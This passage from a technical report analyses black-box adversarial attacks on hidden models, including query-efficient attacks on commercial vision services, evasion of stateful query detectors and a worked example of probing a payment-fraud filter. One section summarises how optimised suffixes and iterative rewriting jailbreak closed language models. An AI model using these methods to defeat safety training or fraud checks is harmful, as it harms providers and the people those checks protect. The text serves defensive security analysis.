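If the hidden model returns scores, the attacker can measure its gradient directly. The standard method, called *finite differences*, raises one input slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and divides the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two inputs:

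gᵢ ≈ (s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change of 1 in input i alone, and h is a small number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries, two for each number. A 20-step attack would take 122,880 queries. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a single gradient takes 301,056 queries.

Random directions reduce the number of queries, because one query can test a change to all the inputs at once. On the payment filter, raising all three inputs by 1 raises the score by 5. The thief multiplies the direction by the change it caused, does the same for other directions, and averages the results:

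| Direction | Change in score | Direction × change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 5 | (5, 5, 5) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1, −1) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 3 | (3, −3, 3) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Average | | (2, 1, 2) |

With only three inputs, this saves nothing. With 3,072, the attacker can stop after a few directions and use a rough estimate. Juuti and colleagues give 100 queries per estimate as the default setting of one well-known attack. If these measure 50 random directions, each forwards and backwards, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about

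√(50 / (50 + 3,072 + 1)) ≈ 0.13,

where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation at all. A step in that direction therefore lowers the score by about an eighth as much as an exact step of the same length. Eight such steps, at 800 queries, do as much as one exact step at 6,144. But the total change to the picture is then about three times as long, because most of each step goes in useless directions.

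Such rough estimates can be enough for an attack to succeed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which getting the signs right for only the largest 20–30% of the gradient's components fooled image classifiers more than 70% of the time. Some attacks don't estimate the gradient at all. The square attack, published in 2020, changes randomly placed squares of an image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

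Juuti and colleagues quote figures for an earlier targeted attack, which needed far more queries when the service returned less information. It took about 10,000 queries per image when the service gave a probability for every class, about 50,000 when it gave only the highest probability, and 2.7 million when it gave only its decision, with no probabilities. Attacks that use only decisions have improved a great deal since 2019, when a provider could reasonably have concluded from these figures that withholding probabilities was a good defence.

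### Searching with decisions alone

When a service returns only "block" or "approve", small changes usually have no visible effect. The attacker can still measure how far an input must move in a given direction before the decision changes, by halving the range again and again. Liu and colleagues describe a method from 2020, RayS, that turns this into a search for the gradient's signs. It moves all inputs by the same amount, some up and some down, and looks for the pattern with the shortest distance to the boundary. The payment filter has these distances:

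| Amount, payments, shop index | Change in score per unit | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| down, down, down | −5 | 0.6 |
| up, down, down | −1 | 3 |
| down, up, down | −3 | 1 |
| down, down, up | −1 | 3 |

The shortest distance belongs to the pattern that the weights would have given, and the thief has found it from decisions alone.

The first attack of this type on deep networks, the boundary attack of 2018, started from an image that the model already got wrong and moved in random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image. This took a very large number of queries. Later methods estimated which way the boundary faces, or flipped the signs of whole blocks of pixels at once. The attack by Liu and colleagues derives a starting pattern from the image's textures without any queries, then flips groups of neighbouring pixels that share a sign. This reduces about 150,000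 separate numbers to between 6,000 and 20,000 groups.

They compared methods on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with 200 photographs and a limit of 5% of the brightness range:

| Method | Success within 100 queries | Success within 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2020) | 15% | 20.5% |
| RayS (2020) | 25% | 89.5% |
| ADBA, the best earlier method | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 66% | 97.5% |

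None of these methods is certain to work on a given input. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes the same weakness in known black-box attacks and aims to provide one that is guaranteed to work. But attackers have little need for that guarantee if they can try again with another photograph or another stolen card.

For the thief, each query is an attempt at a real payment, and it can change the answer to the next one. Suppose refused attempts count towards the day's payments. After the refusal at €400, the card has four payments, and the limit falls from €250 to €200. An attempt at exactly €200 then scores 0 and fails, which lowers the limit to €150. The third attempt, at €100, goes through, but the thief gets only a quarter of the €400 first tried. Testing images against a hosted classifier doesn't change its later answers, so query counts for images probably understate how hard the same search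 would be for a fraudster.

### Attacks on deployed services

Commercial image recognition services keep their weights secret, so attacking them is a realistic test. Liu and colleagues attacked four of these services, using only the returned labels and keeping to the same 5% limit. The query counts are averages over the successful attacks.

| Service | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% success, 105 queries | 100% success, 20 queries |
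| Google | 53%, 28 queries | 100%, 19 queries |
| Tencent | 33%, 26 queries | 75%, 20 queries |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 queries | 90%, 20 queries |

These attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. But they took only about 20 queries, which a provider could easily mistake for ordinary use.

Attackers can also combine the routes by preparing an input on a substitute and then refining it with queries. In 2019, Juuti and colleagues used substitutes this way in a targeted attack on Google's service that took about 500 queries, compared with an estimated 20,000 for an earlier attack that used queries alone. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a similar gain for a targeted attack on ResNet-50 in which the attacker saw only labels. Starting from a change prepared on a substitute cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12,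 but a few took thousands, which raised the average. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports that a combined attack fooled Baidu's service on 92% of 50 images, often before it had made all its queries.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) changed at most 50 pixels of an image within 400 queries and lowered commercial services' confidence in the correct label, sometimes to zero. A drop in confidence is weaker evidence than a wrong answer because the correct label may still rank highest.

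An attack can also fail because the input is changed before it reaches the model. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, altered pictures of cats until a classifier took them for dogs, then saved them as JPEG files, as many websites do automatically. They counted a picture as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 5 percentage points. Only 15% of the pictures from the square attack survived, and 1–2% of those from two other common methods. Their own attack smooths its changes over neighbouring pixels, and 19% of its pictures survived. A laboratory success rate may therefore overstate what works in practice, although an attacker who knows about the compression can allow for it.

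### The same model attacked with and without its weights

To measure what secrecy itself is worth, researchers have to attack one model under both conditions. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, report such figures for ImageNet classifiers that had undergone *adversarial training*, meaning that their developers had trained them on adversarial inputs. The limit was 4/255 of the brightness range, about a third of the limit in Liu and colleagues' tests. The attack with the weights was AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which is the square attack. The table gives success rates:

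| Model | With weights | Without, using scores (square attack) | Without, best transfer from ordinary substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 2.8% |
| Swin-L, a much larger model | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.1% |

Hiding these models' weights makes them harder to attack. Attackers who see only a model's scores succeed about a third as often as attackers who have its weights, and those who rely on ordinary substitute models hardly ever succeed.

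Secrecy protects a model much less without adversarial training. The best black-box attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90% of images under the same limit, while white-box attacks on ordinary classifiers usually succeed on nearly all of them. An ordinary ResNet-50 with hidden weights was therefore fooled about twice as often as an adversarially trained one with open weights (90% against 44%). Combining hidden weights with adversarial training lowered the rate to 16%. A provider who has to choose between the two should choose adversarial training, although it reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. In the collection that Fenaux and colleagues tested, defended models averaged 88% on CIFAR-10 and undefended ones 94%, while on ImageNet the averages were 72% and 76%.

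Hiding a model's weights protects it less when the attacker has a better substitute model. Djilani and colleagues tested an attack that combines transfer with queries, and its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, about half the white-box rate, when they gave it adversarially trained substitutes. Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern for transfer without queries. Their best attack raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 percentage points with an ordinary substitute and by 17.2 with a defended one. Many earlier studies had tested defended models only with ordinary substitutes, which made the models look safer than they were.

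The low success rates may also reflect the weakness of attacks at the time. Liu and colleagues' method fooled adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers about half the time within 1,000 queries, using only their output labels.

Adversarial training is also atypical of defences. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine recent defences against attackers who trained substitute models on the defended model's answers. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25 percentage points compared with no defence. Defences that only hide the defended model's gradient do not hinder such attackers, because they never use it.

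### Hiding only part of a model

Provable inference usually hides some facts about a model and publishes others, so it helps to know which facts matter to an attacker. Systems such as FlashProve reveal the architecture. Oh and colleagues measured what that is worth, using 19 ImageNet classifiers from five families of architecture:

| What the attacker knew | Wrong answers after the attack |
|---|---|
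| Everything, including the weights | 100% |
| The family of architecture | 86.2% |
| Only answers to queries, used to guess the family | 85.7% |
| Nothing about the architecture | 82.2% |

The classifiers got 28–38% of the unaltered images wrong, so these figures don't start from zero. Hiding the weights lowered the attacker's success rate by about 14 percentage points, and hiding the family as well lowered it by only 4 more. That extra benefit mostly disappeared when the attacker could send queries, because 100 answers let the attacker guess the family correctly 90% of the time. Song's effort to hide the architecture may still be worthwhile for protecting trade secrets, but these results suggest that it adds little protection against adversarial inputs.

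Attacks may transfer less well to a hidden model whose architecture is quite different from any the attacker tries. Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, prepared attacks using the convolutional network ResNet-18. The strongest attack fooled the similar ResNet-50 on 97% of images but a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, on only 32%. An attacker who doesn't know which type the hidden model is can prepare the input using both.

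Fenaux and colleagues asked what a provider gains by concealing whether its model is defended. They modeled the problem as a game in which the provider chooses a model and the attacker chooses a substitute. Disclosure lowered the provider's accuracy by at most about one percentage point against individual attacks. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, disclosure did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.18 points on ImageNet. To gain even that much from secrecy, the provider would have to use an undefended model at random about 12% of the time. With provable inference, it would need to commit to both models and prove that it had chosen between them at random.

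Queyrut and colleagues hid part of the weights instead. They considered models that run on users' own devices, where an attacker can read the memory, and proposed placing only the first layers in an enclave. An attack that follows the gradient back from the answer to the input then can't complete the last part of the calculation. They simulated the enclave and measured how many images each model still classified correctly under a strong white-box attack:

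| Model | Images | Nothing hidden | First layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 0% | 87% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | ImageNet | 0% | 67% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 57% |

For ViT-L/16, the hidden part was only 1.3% of the model. These effects of concealment are by far the largest in any of the experiments, but they probably have more to do with the attack than with the models. The simulated attacker replaced the missing part of the gradient with a crude, randomly initialised substitute. A better-prepared attacker could ignore the gradient and send queries, or could train a replacement for the hidden layers, which Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge but expect to be expensive. They also state that their design does not protect against black-box attacks, since those already assume that the attacker can see nothing inside the model.

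A secret key can change what a model computes, rather than only hide its weights. Tanaka and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18 on images scrambled with a secret key, so that each copy worked only with its own key. An attack prepared on one copy always succeeded when the target used the same key. When only the key differed, the strongest attack succeeded on 26% of images. Although this resembles the short, replaceable key that Kerckhoffs wanted, attacks prepared on an ordinary ResNet-18, trained on unscrambled images, fooled the same type of scrambled model 99% of the time. A more thorough scrambling method with larger blocks cut that to 24% but made the model somewhat less accurate. The tests covered only inputs prepared on another model, so they don't show how well the keys would hold up against someone who can query the target.

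### Closed language models

Language models take words as input, so even an attacker who has the weights has to search among possible words, using the gradient as a rough guide. Having the weights therefore helps less than it does with image models.

Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that attacks prepared on open language models can work on closed ones. They optimised text on open models until it reliably defeated the models' safety training, then added it to harmful requests to commercial services. GPT-3.5 complied with nearly nine in ten of the requests, PaLM 2 with about two-thirds and GPT-4 with about half, but Claude 2 with about 2%. One of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the attacks worked so well on OpenAI's models. If so, customers who can collect a service's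 answers can use them to train a better substitute model for preparing attacks.

Other attackers use only the hidden model's replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues reported in the same year that a second language model often needed fewer than 20 attempts to rewrite a refused request into one that succeeded. All these models are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the methods of attack don't depend on a particular model.

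Nasr, Carlini and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences they tested, and the methods that needed no gradients included random search, reinforcement learning and trial and error by people. These three studies show that secrecy isn't enough to keep determined attackers out. They don't measure how much protection it adds, because they didn't compare attacks on the same language model with and without access to its weights under equal conditions.

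### What proofs and commitments change

A proof of inference can be valid even when the model's answer is wrong. If the thief lowers the amount to €240, just under the limit, the provider can prove that the committed model approved the payment, but the merchant loses the money. The proof is still useful in the dispute afterwards because it shows that the provider didn't switch to a cheaper model, which leaves the filter itself as the cause.

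The commitment matters more to an attacker than the proof does, because it keeps the model fixed. An attack on an ordinary service can stop working without warning. Juuti and colleagues mention an altered photograph that fooled Google's service in December 2017, which took an estimated 20,000 queries, but no longer worked by March 2019, after Google had retrained the model. A committed model gives the same answer to the same input for as long as the commitment stands. If it runs in integer arithmetic, even an input that only just crosses the model's decision boundary works every time.

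This makes it worthwhile to put more effort into finding an attack. An image that takes 500 queries to prepare and then gets past a content filter 10,000 times requires one query for every 20 uses. The person who found it can also sell it, and buyers can check the published commitment to confirm that the model hasn't changed since. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a fraud filter's weights change over time. Their point applies to discovered attacks as well as stolen weights, but it is weaker in both cases when a long-lived commitment keeps the weights fixed.

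Reusing an adversarial input is harder for payments than for images, because thieves don't control the card's history. But thieves who have learned that a €240 payment goes through after three earlier payments, at a shop with an index of 2, can wait for another stolen card with a similar history.

The provider can limit how long an attack works by retraining and publishing a new commitment, but only if the new model makes different mistakes. The transfer experiments suggest that two models trained for the same task often make the same ones. Each new version also needs new certificates and audits. Customers and auditors want a model to stay unchanged long enough for them to examine it, which gives attackers the same amount of time.

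## Limiting queries, authenticating inputs and hiding training data

In his 2024 essay, Buterin did not expect hidden weights alone to stop adversarial inputs, so he suggested adding three measures: restrict who may query the model and how often, accept only authenticated inputs, and keep the training data secret while assuring people that nobody has corrupted it. Attackers who had only ordinary substitute models, without the weights or query access, hardly ever fooled adversarially trained classifiers. A provider that could also block most queries and deny attackers a good substitute would therefore be much safer than one that only hides its weights.

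### Limits on queries

Query limits work well against attacks that need a great many queries. Recovering the weights of ResNet-18 from its labels takes more than 500 million queries, so with a daily limit of 1,000 per customer, even a thousand customers working together would need well over a year. But Liu and colleagues fooled a commercial image service with only about 20 queries. Ordinary customers send far more than that, so no practical limit would stop the attack.

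Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. Suppose the payment filter's provider blocks a card after one refusal. A thief with ten stolen cards, each with three earlier payments that day, can try one amount per card at a shop with an index of 2. The thief can find the €250 limit to within 40 cents by starting with a range of €0 to €400 and halving it with each attempt.

A limit on queries makes it harder to train a substitute on the hidden model's answers, but a transfer attack may need no queries, because the attacker can download a substitute instead.

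### Detecting an attack from similar queries

Someone searching for an adversarial input usually sends many slightly different versions of the same input. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives two reasons: each step of the search is small, and an attacker who sees only labels has to sample many points around the current input to find the direction of the next step. The paper's detector recorded each account's queries and banned accounts whose queries were too similar. Attackers can get around this by opening new accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues needed an average of only 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that such detectors assume the service can link queries to identifiable people who hardly cooperate with one another.

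Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each query with earlier queries from all users. Their system rounds an image's pixel values, hashes short stretches of them, and keeps a selection of the hashes as a fingerprint. A small change to the image leaves most of the hashes the same, so the service can reject a query whose fingerprint closely matches an earlier one. Blacklight detected most attacks within 2 to 6 queries. When attackers kept querying after detection, rejecting the detected queries cut their success rate to 0%.

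Feng and colleagues broke this defence by learning from the rejections. Their attacker first sends versions of an image with different amounts of noise, to find out how different two queries must be for the service to accept both. It then adjusts the attack to send queries that are just different enough, and replaces any that the service still rejects. The table shows results for an ImageNet classifier protected by Blacklight. Without these changes, all four attacks failed every time.

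| Attack | What the attacker sees | Success after adapting | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square attack | Scores | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Labels | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 50% | 27,620 |

They put the cost of the extra queries at $1 to $18. In a test on tiny pictures, a stricter threshold raised the share of harmless queries that Blacklight rejected from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch for a given rate of false alarms, so better tuning can bring only limited gains.

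Later detectors look at how a series of queries develops. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) builds a graph linking queries to similar earlier ones, and reports better protection than Blacklight against both ordinary and adaptive attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also tracks the model's answers. In an attack, each query depends on the previous answer, so the probability of the original class drifts over time. Successive frames from a surveillance camera also look alike, but their probabilities show no such trend. In one test, Blacklight flagged 96 of 100 harmless sequences of camera frames as attacks, while the new detector flagged none and caught all 100 real attacks.

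Lee and colleagues also mix a secret random number, a salt, into the rounding of pixel values, so that attackers can't easily work out which changes will go unnoticed. They report that two of Feng's adaptive attacks never beat this part of their detector within 50,000 queries. However, in their tests the same two attacks never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, which weakens this evidence. Their detector also needs about 45 queries on average to recognise an attack on ImageNet photographs, more than twice as many as Liu and colleagues needed against commercial services.

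Similar queries are a poor warning sign for a payment filter, because thousands of people may spend €4 at the same chain of coffee shops on the same morning. Harmless photographs, by contrast, are rarely near-copies of each other.

Detecting attacks also complicates proofs of inference. A provider that rejects a query has no answer to prove correct, so it could turn away any customer by claiming to have seen an attack. To rule that out, the provider would have to commit to its detector and its record of past queries, and prove that each rejection followed from them.

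### Inputs signed by a camera

A service can also refuse any input that doesn't come from a trusted device. Buterin's example was World, an identity project formerly called Worldcoin. World's Orb, a spherical device, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human before World issues them an ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). Since October 2026, Zoom's business customers have been able to use these IDs to show that the people on a call are not deepfakes.

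According to its maker, Tools for Humanity, the current Orb processes the images itself and turns the iris into a numeric code. It has a separate chip for signing data, and thermal, infrared and 3D sensors for detecting fraud. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin makes core components of iris biometric imaging software open source* adds that the manufacturer pairs the signing chip cryptographically with the main processor. A copy of World's white paper in WorldDAO's *The Orb* says the signature is meant to show that a code came from a genuine Orb and not from "an attacker's laptop".

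This blocks the usual attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker uploads a file with carefully altered pixels. The attacker must instead visit an Orb and put a physical object in front of it for each attempt. World depends on this more than on secret weights, since it has published the software that converts eye images into codes. Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code* reports that World also released some of the code for the signing chip, which stores a private key.

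But the signature shows only that the camera took the picture, and it may have photographed a fake. Buterin noted that patches or jewellery worn on the face can fool biometric models. An attacker can design such an object on a substitute model by choosing a pattern that works across most simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. The alteration has to be larger than in a digital file, because the camera would not capture very faint changes.

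The Orb's extra sensors make this harder, because a fake eye also needs a plausible temperature and shape. World's white paper concedes that no such hardware can be perfectly secure and argues, in the part copied as WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, that what matters is how much effort an attack takes. An attacker who extracted an Orb's signing key, as researchers have done with the keys of Intel's and AMD's enclaves, could sign any code without making a fake eye. Torpey reports that World now offers to place Orbs in clients' offices, which may give insiders more time alone with one.

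Signing inputs protects the payment filter even less. A card terminal could sign the amount, time and shop so that nobody could forge them, but a thief who spends €240 instead of €400 is still making a real payment, which the terminal would sign correctly.

### When the provider can't read the inputs

Li and colleagues assume that the defender can read the queries. Under private inference, two nearly identical images arrive as ciphertexts or random shares that look unrelated, so the provider can't tell an attack from ordinary use.

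The provider can still count queries, even without knowing who sends them. Suppose the limit is 20 a day. Each customer registers once and keeps a secret number k. With query number i, the customer sends the tag

H(k, service, date, i),

where H is a hash function, together with a zero-knowledge proof that k belongs to a registered customer, that i is a whole number from 1 to 20, and that the tag is correct. The provider rejects any tag it has seen before. Each customer has only 20 valid tags for the day, and the provider can't link them to each other or to a name.

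World ID meets part of this need. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes one-time tags, called nullifiers, that keep different services from recognising the same user. Proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), so an attacker who wants 21 accounts needs 21 people. Attackers could pay people to lend their accounts, though. Requiring a World ID would also exclude many honest customers, because World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

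The provider can't tell 20 harmless queries from a 20-query attack just by counting them. To tell them apart, it would have to run the detector inside the encrypted computation and learn only whether a query resembles an earlier one. World does something similar when it checks a new iris code against everyone else's. Several parties hold random-looking fragments of the codes and compare them without any party seeing a whole code. Inversed Tech's *Biometric security at any scale*, by a contributor to the system, says the developers also built an early prototype with homomorphic encryption. World launched its current method in June 2025, according to Biometric Update.

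World's system is good evidence that private comparison works on a large scale, but World needs it only once per person. An AI provider would need it for every query, on top of the overhead of private inference.

The customer could instead compute the fingerprint and prove that it matches the encrypted input. This would take much less encrypted computation, but the customer would have to know the salt, so an attacker could test in private which changes go unnoticed. The fingerprint might also reveal the input, because a provider could hash every plausible combination of amount, payment count and shop index until one matched. Unless someone breaks into it, an enclave avoids both problems, because it can read the input, keep the salt secret and send the provider only the verdict.

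With any of these methods, the attacker still learns which queries the service rejected, which is the information Feng's attacks use. A provider could instead send suspected attackers plausible but false answers, but it couldn't prove that these answers came from the committed model.

### Hiding the training data

An attacker who cannot query the hidden model depends on having a good substitute model. Lee and colleagues write that the substitute's training data must closely resemble the hidden model's for the attack to transfer, so keeping the data secret should make transfer attacks less effective. Secrecy probably helps a payment filter more than an image classifier, because anyone can collect photographs of cats, but few outsiders have millions of payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. However, a dishonest merchant knows its own payments and which of them turned out to be fraud.

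Secret data offers little protection without a limit on queries, because an attacker can train a substitute on the hidden model's answers instead.

For the proof of training, an auditor can vouch for the committed data without publishing them, but the provider normally also declares its training procedure, which tells attackers how to train a similar model. If the procedure includes adversarial training, attackers can train their substitute the same way, which Fenaux and colleagues found makes their attacks much more effective.

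Buterin suggested that an organisation run by its members could decide who may submit training data and who may query the model, while encryption protects the whole process, from training data to answers. This would hide the data from attackers, but nobody could inspect the records for signs of poisoning. The organisation would have to specify its checks beforehand and run them under encryption, as with attack detection.

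### Making a secret work like a key

The salt in Lee's detector resembles the key that Kerckhoffs wanted, because it is short and the provider can replace it without retraining the model. Other researchers have tried to build such a secret into the model itself.

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) proposes training many classifiers, each on a different random division of the classes into two groups. One might learn to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. Each classifier votes on which group an input belongs to, so each class has its own pattern of expected votes. The service returns the class whose pattern is closest to the actual votes, or refuses to answer if none is close enough. The divisions are secret, so the attacker doesn't know which votes to change.

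The security proof rests on an assumption about a single classifier: any alteration prepared without knowing its division fails to fool it with a probability of at least δ. If there are M classifiers and the service tolerates a share r of wrong votes, the attacker's chance of success is below

exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With 200 classifiers, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 1 in 8,000. If δ is 0.3, it rises to 37%, and at 0.2 it guarantees nothing. In tests on CIFAR-10, the assumption held for most pairs of classes but failed for many images that the attacker wanted the model to label as frogs. This was apparently because the classifiers learned to recognise frogs whichever group they were in.

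The proof also covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance. Shi and colleagues tested the design against ten rounds of adaptive queries, with good results, but their attacker used a two-layer substitute model and a single gradient step, a weak attack by current standards. They say the method doesn't combine well with adversarial training. The method also can't help the payment filter, because the filter has only two classes and there is only one useful way to divide them.

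The provider draws the random divisions once, before training, so an ordinary commitment to the finished classifiers covers them. New divisions require new training and a new commitment, so the provider cannot use them as a key that it changes at will.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, give each customer a slightly different model, so that an attack developed on one customer's copy may fail on another's. Training each copy separately took over an hour and added about 78 megabytes of weights. Their alternative is to add a small component to one trained model, controlled by a 2-kilobyte secret for each copy. It creates artificial bumps and holes in the model's scores that lead an attacker's search to different places in different copies. The table shows how often an adversarial input found on one copy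 also fooled another, for two attacks that use only labels:

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, GeoDA | Traffic signs, HopSkipJump | Traffic signs, GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.8% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Secret component only | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Both | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

With identical copies, every figure would be 100%. But the attacks still succeeded at least 94% of the time on the copy that the attacker could query, so the method protects only customers whose copy the attacker can't access. The protection also declined steadily as more buyers pooled their copies. The bumps mislead the attacker's search but don't remove the model's original weaknesses, so an attacker might do better by ignoring them and preparing the input on an ordinary substitute model, as happened with earlier defences that hid the gradient.

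A small model leaves little room for such differences. Suppose a second merchant's payment filter has the weights (2.1, 1, 2, −12). It gives the thief's €240 payment, which the original filter approves, a score of 0.04 and blocks it. But a €235 payment passes both filters, so the thief only has to leave a slightly larger margin.

A provider can give customers varied copies of a model and still use a fixed commitment. It commits once to the shared weights and a list of the customers' secrets, then proves that each answer came from those weights and the receiving customer's secret. Customers lose the assurance that they all get the same model, and the provider could choose a secret that treats one merchant worse. The customer or an auditor could prevent this by helping to generate each secret, in the same way as a joint random seed for training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the provider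 could also use the secrets to trace an adversarial input to the copy used to develop it, which might deter customers who have given their real names.
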